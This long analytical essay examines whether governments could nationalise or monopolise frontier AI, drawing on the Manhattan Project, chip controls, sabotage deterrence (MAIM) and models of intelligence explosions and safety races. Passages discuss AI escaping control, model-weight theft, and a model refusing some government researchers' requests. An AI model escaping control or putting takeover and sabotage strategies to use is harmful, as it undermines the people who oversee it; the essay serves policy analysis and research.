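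A government that buys access to a model may not get the abilities most useful for building its successor. The released version of Mythos was already quite strict about requests related to improving AI, according to economist Tyler Cowen's June post on Marginal Revolution, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. A government can negotiate for fewer restrictions, but if it has only the public version, it has less help in building the next model than even a junior researcher at the company that made it.

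Recent discoveries in cryptography are further evidence that private companies are ahead of the government. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Breaking and protecting codes is the NSA's speciality, but here the companies the brought the news to the US government before announcing it publicly. On 3 December, the White House had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

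The NSA may have known about the weaknesses and kept quiet, as code-breakers usually would. But if the companies had not reported what their models found, the government might not have learned of it. Anyone planning a military project would have to explain how it would overtake companies that can find such weaknesses with models they have not yet put on sale.

### How China steers its developers

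The Chinese government has less need to own the country's AI companies because it has so many ways to put pressure on them, according to an article in the Cairo Review, which calls this "state steering". Besides its hold on purchasing, model registration and computing power, the government can work through Communist Party channels and security reviews. American supporters of a state project often assume that China could take over its AI companies overnight, which the article says is only partly true.

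China's control over computing is especially relevant to self-improving AI because a government that supplies a developer's chips can slow its research before a model exists. The American veto in June came after the models had gone on sale. The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to invest more in computing, and the current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and allocating them. A company can escape this control by renting computers abroad. The Cairo Review lists that kind of escape among the events that might lead Beijing to take harder measures, along with a war over Taiwan, a serious accident, and an American breakthrough while China still depended on companies it could not direct.

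Even then, it expects tighter licensing and direct instructions before any seizure. China's best developers need top engineers, paying customers and freedom to experiment, and a company that lost these could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Official plans for better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes suggest the government knows this.

The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved with the military as Anthropic and OpenAI are with the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies. The lack of evidence means less in China because reporters and courts there expose much less of what the army does. Still, it is odd to justify an American military project by citing a Chinese one without evidence that it exists.

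### The forecast of soft nationalisation

Many analysts expect the United States to gain influence over AI companies gradually, without owning them. They reason that full nationalisation would be expensive, would face years of lawsuits and might wreck the industry that gives America its lead. Reporting rules, access agreements, inspectors, export controls and seats on boards could meet most of the government's security needs at a lower cost. Officials would use stronger measures as they grew more worried, and treat a takeover as a last resort.

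The Cairo Review divides this path into stages. The government first learns through reports and tests what the companies are doing. It then requires its approval for some releases. After that it brings developers into secret work, reserves chips and electricity for them and comes to depend on their models. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a training run that officials learn about too late.

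This describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's forecast does. Officials tested models before release, blocked two of them and delayed another, and Anthropic's engineers went to work inside the NSA. However, the steps did not come in order, and a president who dislikes regulation can loosen control as quickly as he tightened it. The September accord relied on the companies' own promises, only three months after the government shut down Anthropic's best models.

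The forecast is also so broad that it would be hard to disprove. Soft nationalisation would include both a reporting rule and a government official with the final say over every training run, though the official would give the state far more control over self-improving AI. A more precise test is whether officials can stop or redirect a model's research before the company wants to release anything. No American measure of 2026 gave them that power. The closest is the limit on employees' access during reviews, which would last at most 30 days.

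Cowen's June post argues that pressure might stay limited because the government wants the companies to stay in business, attract investors, keep selling abroad and stay ahead of China, and a long ban works against all of these aims. He guessed correctly that officials would let the models return with a few more safeguards. He also predicted that the same thing would happen with other models, and GPT-5.6 was delayed about two weeks later. Cowen sits on an Anthropic advisory board, as he discloses in his column *A Dangerous Turn in AI*.

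These constraints would matter less in an emergency. If officials believed that one company's AI was about to escape control, or to give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, they would care much less about share prices. They could send police to a data centre and cut the power within hours, whatever the courts decided afterwards. That would stop the work, but the government would need people with the right expertise to continue it.

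### Whether the staff could resist

Cowen's list of constraints includes the claim that the government could not nationalise these companies "and then proceed to run them effectively". He gives no reason, but an obvious one is that the researchers could quit. Government agents could quickly seize the chips, the code and the weights, but much of what makes a frontier developer work is tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people have never written down. jhallard treats this as a central obstacle to seizure. American law does not let the government force people to keep working for it, and OpenAI employees showed how much influence they have in 2023, when they got their chief executive back by threatening to resign.

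A secret project would also exclude some of the companies' staff from the start. Cowen notes that foreigners make up a significant share of the companies' best people, and the June order cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the model they had helped build. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that such orders would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

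If AI takes over the researchers' work, though, their threat to leave will no longer deter a government, which could wait until then to seize a company and keep it running without them. On this argument, staff can resist a takeover only for the next few years, until self-improving AI arrives.

Amdahl's law suggests that the penalty for losing the original staff would disappear late in the automation of AI development, and then quickly. Suppose that building a new generation of AI takes the original staff 100 days without AI's help, and that government replacements would need four times as long. If everyone left, the work would take 400 days. If AI did 90 percent of the work at twelve times human speed, the figure that Anthropic's staff gave METR for their own gain in productivity, its part would take 7.5 days and the original staff's part 10, for a total of 17.5 days. With the replacements,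 the total would be 47.5 days, or 2.7 times as long. If AI did 99 percent of the work, the replacements would take only about a third longer than the original staff.

These numbers are invented, apart from the twelve, and they leave out two things that would weaken the staff's position. The AI could teach the replacements, since it would have written most of the code, and some of the original staff would probably stay for the money or out of patriotism. But the last tasks people hand over to the AI may be the ones that need the most judgement, such as deciding whether a model's good behaviour is genuine. Replacements might do those tasks just as fast but worse, and a government in a hurry might not notice.

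AI that does the researchers' work might also be an obstacle to a government takeover. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban partly because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Claude had already refused some requests from government researchers. A seized copy would keep that training. Officials would have to retrain it to cooperate, and if the staff had left, they would need the same model's help to do so. Retraining could take much longer than the few days the Pentagon needed to cut Anthropic off, and nobody outside the company would be well placed to judge whether it had worked.

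## Whether a monopoly could last against rivals, theft and sabotage

A government that took over every American developer, and kept their staff, would have a monopoly only until somebody abroad built the same AI or stole it. Aschenbrenner hopes that would take two years or more. Other writers have argued for decades that nobody can hold back this technology for long.

### The argument that a ban moves the work elsewhere

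In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought governments could not prevent it, even if all of them were terrified of it. All advances in automation give such a large economic or military edge, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

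A monopoly is a ban on everyone except one builder, so Vinge's argument about bans applies to it too. The argument assumes that "someone else" has the means to continue. That was reasonable in 1993, because Vinge expected progress to come largely from general improvements in computer hardware. He also thought superhuman intelligence might emerge from computer networks or from closer links between people and computers, which no legislator would recognise as AI projects.

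Vinge also assumed that everyone would see the machine as an advantage, yet he doubted that its builder could control it. He thought a superhuman machine would talk its way out of any physical confinement, and that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. His argument is a reason to expect a race, but it doesn't show that the winner would benefit.

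In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that no state would give up the AI research behind military robots. The American military had gone from 10 Predator drones in 2001 to 180 by the end of 2007, and he expected robots to do most of the fighting within about 25 years. He thought a treaty would not help, because inspectors could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, which take large factories to build. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote, so a country would struggle to enforce a ban among its own residents.

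McGinnis wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI", AI that would not harm people. He proposed that panels of scientists award grants, as they do for medical research, because officials did not know enough to write rules for friendly AI or to define a prize. If friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help protect people from other AI.

McGinnis's plan assumes that researchers can make AI safe by programming it to take account of human values, which the MIRI team would deny. It also assumes that America is more trustworthy than its rivals. His assumption that AI research could be done in a garage has held up worst, because frontier AI now takes vast data centres, which governments can find much more easily. But if AI research had stayed as cheap as he expected, rivals could soon have wiped out the head start he was counting on.

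### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted four years, despite some of the strictest secrecy of the war.

OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Energy Department, describes how the project's secrecy failed. Soviet intelligence heard of the idea of an Allied bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its organisation to build one. The following April, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin because British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Security officers caught several informants and drafted some suspects into the army to remove them from sensitive work. But they missed Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who were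 spying independently. Most of the informants volunteered out of conviction, so checking for bribes would not have found them.

The first Soviet bomb had almost the same design as the one the Americans tested in 1945. OSTI estimates that spying brought it forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that the spy Klaus Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a 1950 press report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. On these estimates, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

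Soviet scientists still did their own research despite the stolen documents. Their leader, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell them about the espionage. He suggested promising ideas at meetings and let them do the research themselves, as Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports in a summary of work by the historian David Holloway. Captured German scientists and material the Americans published after the war also helped. The Soviet scientists also knew for certain that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

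The United States and Britain also tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union by taking control of foreign sources of ore and restricting exports of processing equipment. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains that the best American ore was at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. This slowed the Soviet programme, but much less than American analysts believed. In 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most likely date, and they repeated that forecast five days before the Soviet test.

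The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to produce uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. But prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had far too little ore for that, and the analysts believed the surveys. They did not know that Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals.

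The Americans had made the opposite mistake about Germany. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues note in *Book Review Roundtable* that senior officials repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no significant bomb programme. The officials became confident of this only after Allied troops reached the German laboratories and scientists.

### How an AI monopoly would leak

A thief with enough chips could start using a stolen AI model almost at once, because the model's weights are the finished product. A spy could carry a bomb design out of Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to find the uranium and build the reactors. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warned that even if AGI was expensive to develop, people could copy it cheaply, so it might spread quickly.

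Chips, like uranium, are physical objects, and very few factories can make the best ones. A state with a tenth as many chips as the leader could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model that does AI research. This would be a serious handicap, but the state would have the same model as the leader and could use it to find ways to get more out of fewer chips.

The Manhattan Project counts against the claim that a government would keep model weights safe. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had known all about it. The secure site Aschenbrenner describes would hold a few hundred researchers. China might find fewer sympathisers in America than Stalin did, but its spies can also break in through computer networks. But the weights of a large model make an enormous file, and guards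 can make it harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves a building.

Limits on data do not protect methods, since an employee can explain a useful idea in conversation. Staff also change employers, and companies publish some of their research. A rival with access to a model can train another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the original's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. A monopolist could keep its best models off the market and forbid its staff to publish, but Flerov's letter shows that a sudden stop in publication can alert a rival.

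Some rivals let anyone download their models. The best of these models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones. An American monopolist could not stop Chinese companies from publishing models, so its monopoly would cover only the latest few months of progress unless China chose to stop publishing. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. When one of these models can do most of an AI researcher's job, every government and company with enough chips could use it to start the same process of self-improvement.

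Training also gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips did not get cheaper. A latecomer could then match today's best models, but the leader would have used the same savings to move further ahead.

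The price of using a model is not a reliable measure of what it cost to create. A company can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one and charge customers very little for it, but somebody had to pay for the large model first. A newcomer without access to a large model would have to pay much more.

Meta's experience shows that money alone has not been enough to reach the frontier, so an experienced developer close behind threatens a monopoly more than a rich newcomer does. A government could use the law to restrain such a developer at home. The US government took only days to block Anthropic's newest models in June, but it has no such power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, so an American monopoly would probably last for months rather than years unless the United States could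 actively hold China back.

### Chip controls and hidden data centres

The most practical way to hold a rival back is to deny it chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons and proposes that governments control them similarly. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, governments would license exports, track the chips and stop smugglers. Chips could also report their location, so an exporter would know if a buyer had moved them.

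They mainly want to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which is easier than holding back China. China is a huge market for chip companies and has strong reasons to learn to make its own chips. The US government has also loosened its controls, as the Nvidia deal showed.

Chip controls become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose controls left China with a ninth of the computing power it wanted. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model to a third each year, China could train the model it had originally wanted after two years. The controls would have delayed China by two years, which could be very valuable during an intelligence explosion, but they would not have stopped it for good. If AI sped up the search for better methods, the delay would be shorter.

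Anyone enforcing a monopoly would also need to find secret projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that satellites will easily spot undeclared data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the largest ones produce too much heat to hide easily underground. They are probably right about the buildings, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. In 1947 the CIA had better evidence, including records of calcium shipments, and still misjudged how the Soviet Union was using the calcium.

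Inspectors could learn more if both sides let them in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using AI to check what a data centre is running without revealing its owner's secrets to the other side. But a country that agreed to inspections would most likely expect the right to inspect American data centres in return, and a promise that America would observe the same limits. Such inspections are therefore more useful for enforcing a shared limit than for protecting one country's monopoly.

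The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues backs up its inspections by explicitly allowing member countries to attack a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues made this explicit so that governments that do not believe in the danger would still take the threat of attack seriously. Narrow airstrikes would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once the project was no longer a threat.

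### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. It rejects a single American project like Aschenbrenner's because China would notice the project and would not sit still while America tried to dominate it. *The Manhattan Trap* made the same point as a warning about war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the fear of attack could keep the peace, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning goes like this:

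1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them too. Either way, the rivals' survival is at stake.
2. Rivals understand this, so they spy on one another's AI projects.
3. They can also wreck those projects, because data centres are large and exposed, most companies' security is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.
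4. A state that tries to build a superintelligence for itself should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.
5. Knowing this, states do not try, although they go on developing AI that does not threaten anyone's survival.

The attacks would escalate in steps that both sides understood. A state might start by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, then launch open cyberattacks. It would bomb a data centre only if all this failed. The next step would be wider war. Barnett and Scher think something like this could happen without anyone adopting it as a policy, if sabotage turns out to be easy enough.

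To keep the arrangement stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make their willingness to attack well known, improve their cyberweapons so that they do not need missiles, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, leaving each country exposed to the other's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed. Harris and Harris also wanted remote sites, but wanted them to be as hard to sabotage as possible, which is incompatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice.

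The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference with a formula. Suppose launching a nuclear first strike means a loss of *I* for the attacker. The strike destroys the enemy's weapons with probability *π*; otherwise, retaliation causes a further loss of *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attacker with an even chance of success would need to gain more than 102, and one with a 10 percent chance would need to gain more than 910. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success low, so neither side has to strike first.

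In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot strike back, because a winner that controls its AGI dominates everyone. If the winner loses control, the loser suffers too. Each side therefore has a reason to act early, so MAIM relies on preventing a rival from succeeding rather than punishing it afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

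### What rivals could see

MAIM works only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but they do not reveal new methods. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies could report it, or in any of dozens of places. A spy close enough to measure a rival's progress could also steal its secrets, so the rival cannot know which the spy came to do.

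Wrongly concluding that a rival is building superintelligence could be disastrous, and so could failing to notice that it is. In the article's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model and China builds superintelligence first. The history of the atomic bomb includes both kinds of mistake. Even developers do not always know what their own AI is doing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

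Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but say the problem arises in any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor information would push frightened states towards attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed inspections would at least improve the information. This is a fair answer to critics who would let the race continue, but it does not show that governments could learn enough about rivals' projects to make the threats work.

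### Where to draw the red line

A threat also has to make clear what would trigger it. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks nobody can specify that trigger. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no obvious moment to attack.

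Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is such a moment, when a rival hands its AI research over entirely to AI. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating the attack would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid.

Companies are automating research gradually, which makes it hard for a rival to decide when to attack. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research that Claude leads grew to about a quarter within six months. A rival could attack when AI's share of the work reached 50, 90 or 100 percent, but nothing special happens at any of these figures, and outsiders would know the share only if the company disclosed it. Progress might already be very fast by the time humans had no part in the research. Another critic,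 David Abecassis, warned that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts give it months or years, which would leave time to respond if spies noticed quickly that it had begun.

States could set earlier red lines, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Rivals could check compliance with such a limit more easily, but it would also forbid much harmless work, and states would have to agree on it or risk a war over an ordinary commercial model.

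### Whether the threat would work

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the plan, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so a state with a 20 percent chance of escaping sabotage might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. The delay might buy time, but that is a much weaker result than stopping the project.

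Stopping a country's AI programme could take a lot of force. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the Allies sent three commando raids and 140 bombers over 16 months against one Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for nuclear research. The plant was in occupied territory, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but the victim could repair the damage. Even the physical attack that Harris and Harris described would close a data centre for perhaps only a year.

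Threatening to sabotage a rival's project can start a war even if the threat cannot reliably stop the project. Mazarr and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that it sees threats everywhere. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that MAIM could work only if leaders on both sides believed in it, and that in a crisis there is always someone who has not been informed. It also expects MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and methods will eventually let states build dangerous AI with less equipment. But it acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also make war more likely.

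If governments already fear a rival's superintelligence enough to consider an attack, agreed steps and warnings are better than improvised ones. Otherwise, announcing a policy of sabotage could create that fear. Mazarr reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts see the AI contest as gradual and do not expect a sudden and decisive defeat.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each protects its data centres, spreads them out and keeps up with the other's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI systems that could survive an attack, so that nobody would gain much by attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state could prevent war by convincing its rivals that it would not use its AI to dominate them.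 Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would believe such a promise from the United States.

These proposals for resilience suit a world in which several countries have advanced AI. A monopolist could use the same measures to protect its own data centres, but it could no longer stop its rivals if they protected and scattered theirs too.

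## How a lead and the number of rivals change the risk

An American monopoly that lasted only a few months could still be important if AI improved enormously in that time. Its effect on safety would depend on how the monopolist used those months and how its rivals reacted. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of both. The models are too simple to forecast anything, but they show which assumptions are needed to conclude that a monopoly would be safer.

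### When feedback speeds up research

An intelligence explosion can happen only if the extra research labour that better AI supplies outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the equation that most recent models use, d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*. *A* measures how efficiently AI turns computing power into research labour, and the equation gives how fast *A* grows. If *r* is 1, *A* doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

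When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, *r* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power *λ*, which is usually less than two because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2 to the power *β*. Research therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if *λ* is smaller.

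Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. Doubling *A* doubles the research labour, which raises the growth rate by 52 percent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by 24 percent. Together, these effects make growth about 15 percent faster, and the next doubling speeds it up again. If *β* were 0.8, growth would be about 13 percent slower after each doubling, and the explosion would not last.

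Forethought has published some of the main attempts to estimate which force is stronger. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from past software progress that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of a growing economy that pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors.

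Nobody expects infinite growth, and these estimates are very uncertain even about finite growth. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), one of its authors agreed that the limits of software were far more uncertain than the paper's simulations assumed. He accepted that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would also make small ones more likely.

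Ord thinks the standard equation makes runaway growth look too easy because it treats progress as continuous. In practice AI improves in rounds, since each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. He proves that growth can become infinite only if the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, which makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each round of improvement took at least a month, at most 48 rounds would fit into those four years, and growth would stay finite however much each round added.

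Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced the slow human steps, continue at a steady but much faster rate, then level off as it approached some limit of hardware, training data or intelligence itself. He does not find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup in research would give the world a decade of progress every year.

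### Reasons to expect less

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI's intelligence could keep growing fast long enough to go far beyond that of humans. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it.

His best evidence concerns ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put far more people and money into research as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18. Supporters of the explosion can answer that AI would supply this kind of increase in researchers. The dispute then returns to whether *λ* is greater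 than *β* for AI software, which examples from drugs and chips cannot settle.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes, and physical limits such as the energy chips need. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in abilities such as playing chess. Whether the gains look linear depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites chess players' Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord points out.

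In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) identifies another limit. Adding researchers can speed up progress only so much, though most models assume that enough of them could make it arbitrarily fast. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try out changes one after another. Similarly, a million AI researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work among them and combine their results. Trammell thinks better tools for doing this would raise the limit. If the tools improved as fast as the number of researchers grew, the limit would not delay an explosion. If they improved more slowly, an explosion could take longer or never happen. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve, and suggests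 measuring it by giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents.

These objections are reasons to doubt that an explosion would run for many rounds. They matter less to the argument over monopoly, because even a temporary speed-up could change a race. A government would also struggle to predict how long a speed-up would last. Ord shows that no one can tell from measurements over a limited period whether growth will run away. He suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds could get.

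### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its rival when it automates its research, and its progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

However, the rival is still only six months behind on the calendar. If automation also makes the rival's research ten times faster, the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months. The lead is the same length, but each month of it now brings far more progress. Where a month might once have brought a slightly better model, it might now bring a new class of weapon. This is why Ord thinks self-improving AI makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

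A smaller speed-up would produce a smaller gap. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about eleven months of progress at the earlier rate. The gap would close if the leader's progress levelled off while the rival's continued, and it could close suddenly if the rival stole the model.

A leader could instead use its lead for safety. If it stopped improving its AI for all six months and had the AI do safety research, it might complete five years' worth before the rival caught up, but it would then have no lead left. If it paused for three months and raced for three, it could do two and a half years' worth of safety research and still end up two and a half years ahead. The speed-up makes a pause more productive but also makes continuing to race more tempting, because each month spent on safety means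 giving up ten months' worth of progress at the old pace.

Expecting five years of safety research in six months is probably too optimistic. Ord expects automation to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. A company's managers still have to think about what the research found, and the rest of society has to respond, and better AI at the company doesn't make either happen ten times faster.

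In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the value of delay. In his model, part of the danger comes from training stronger AI and part from having dangerous AI in use. A pause stops only the first. A year of safety research cuts both kinds of danger at every later stage by about 64 percent, and six months by about 40 percent. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month period of rapid progress, so a leader would have to pause before then to use its lead well. Gan chose the numbers to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are no more reliable than the group's judgement.

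*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that want only profits, which a disaster would end for both. If the danger is high enough, the firm in front races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its competitor catches up. Aschenbrenner hopes that a government would use part of its lead to work on safety. By the same logic, self-interest could be enough reason to do so, but only if the government sees the danger clearly and cares more about avoiding it than about staying ahead.

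### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, calculates how much safety a developer would give up to stay in front. Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster.

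A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its hostility to the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the capability of all the others, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d* (the paper writes this as Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can respond in two ways:

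- It can overtake the leader by choosing a level of safety just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also the value of this choice.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team then gets 1 − *e*, so this choice is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team does at least as well by letting the leader win as by overtaking it, as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as *d*/*e* without tempting the second team to overtake it. Since safety cannot go above 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*.

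With a lead of 0.2 and the highest level of hostility, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If hostility falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. The risk is zero once the lead is as large as the hostility. It is also zero for a team without rivals, which has no reason to cut safety.

That zero is an assumption that favours a monopoly, because every team in the model can make its AI perfectly safe by going slowly enough. MIRI would deny that this is possible. The model also measures only the danger from competition, and a lone builder could still be careless, badly managed or wrong about how safe its AI was.

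### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own. The last case is plausible, since a company may know how many chips and engineers it has without knowing how close it is to building superintelligence.

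The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with the highest hostility. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, so the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

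A team that does not know its position relative to its rivals has to choose one level of safety for every situation. If it cuts safety, it takes an unnecessary risk whenever it would have won anyway. Teams that know a race is close cut safety as far as they need to. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but its safety cannot rise above the maximum of 1 to make up for the close races.

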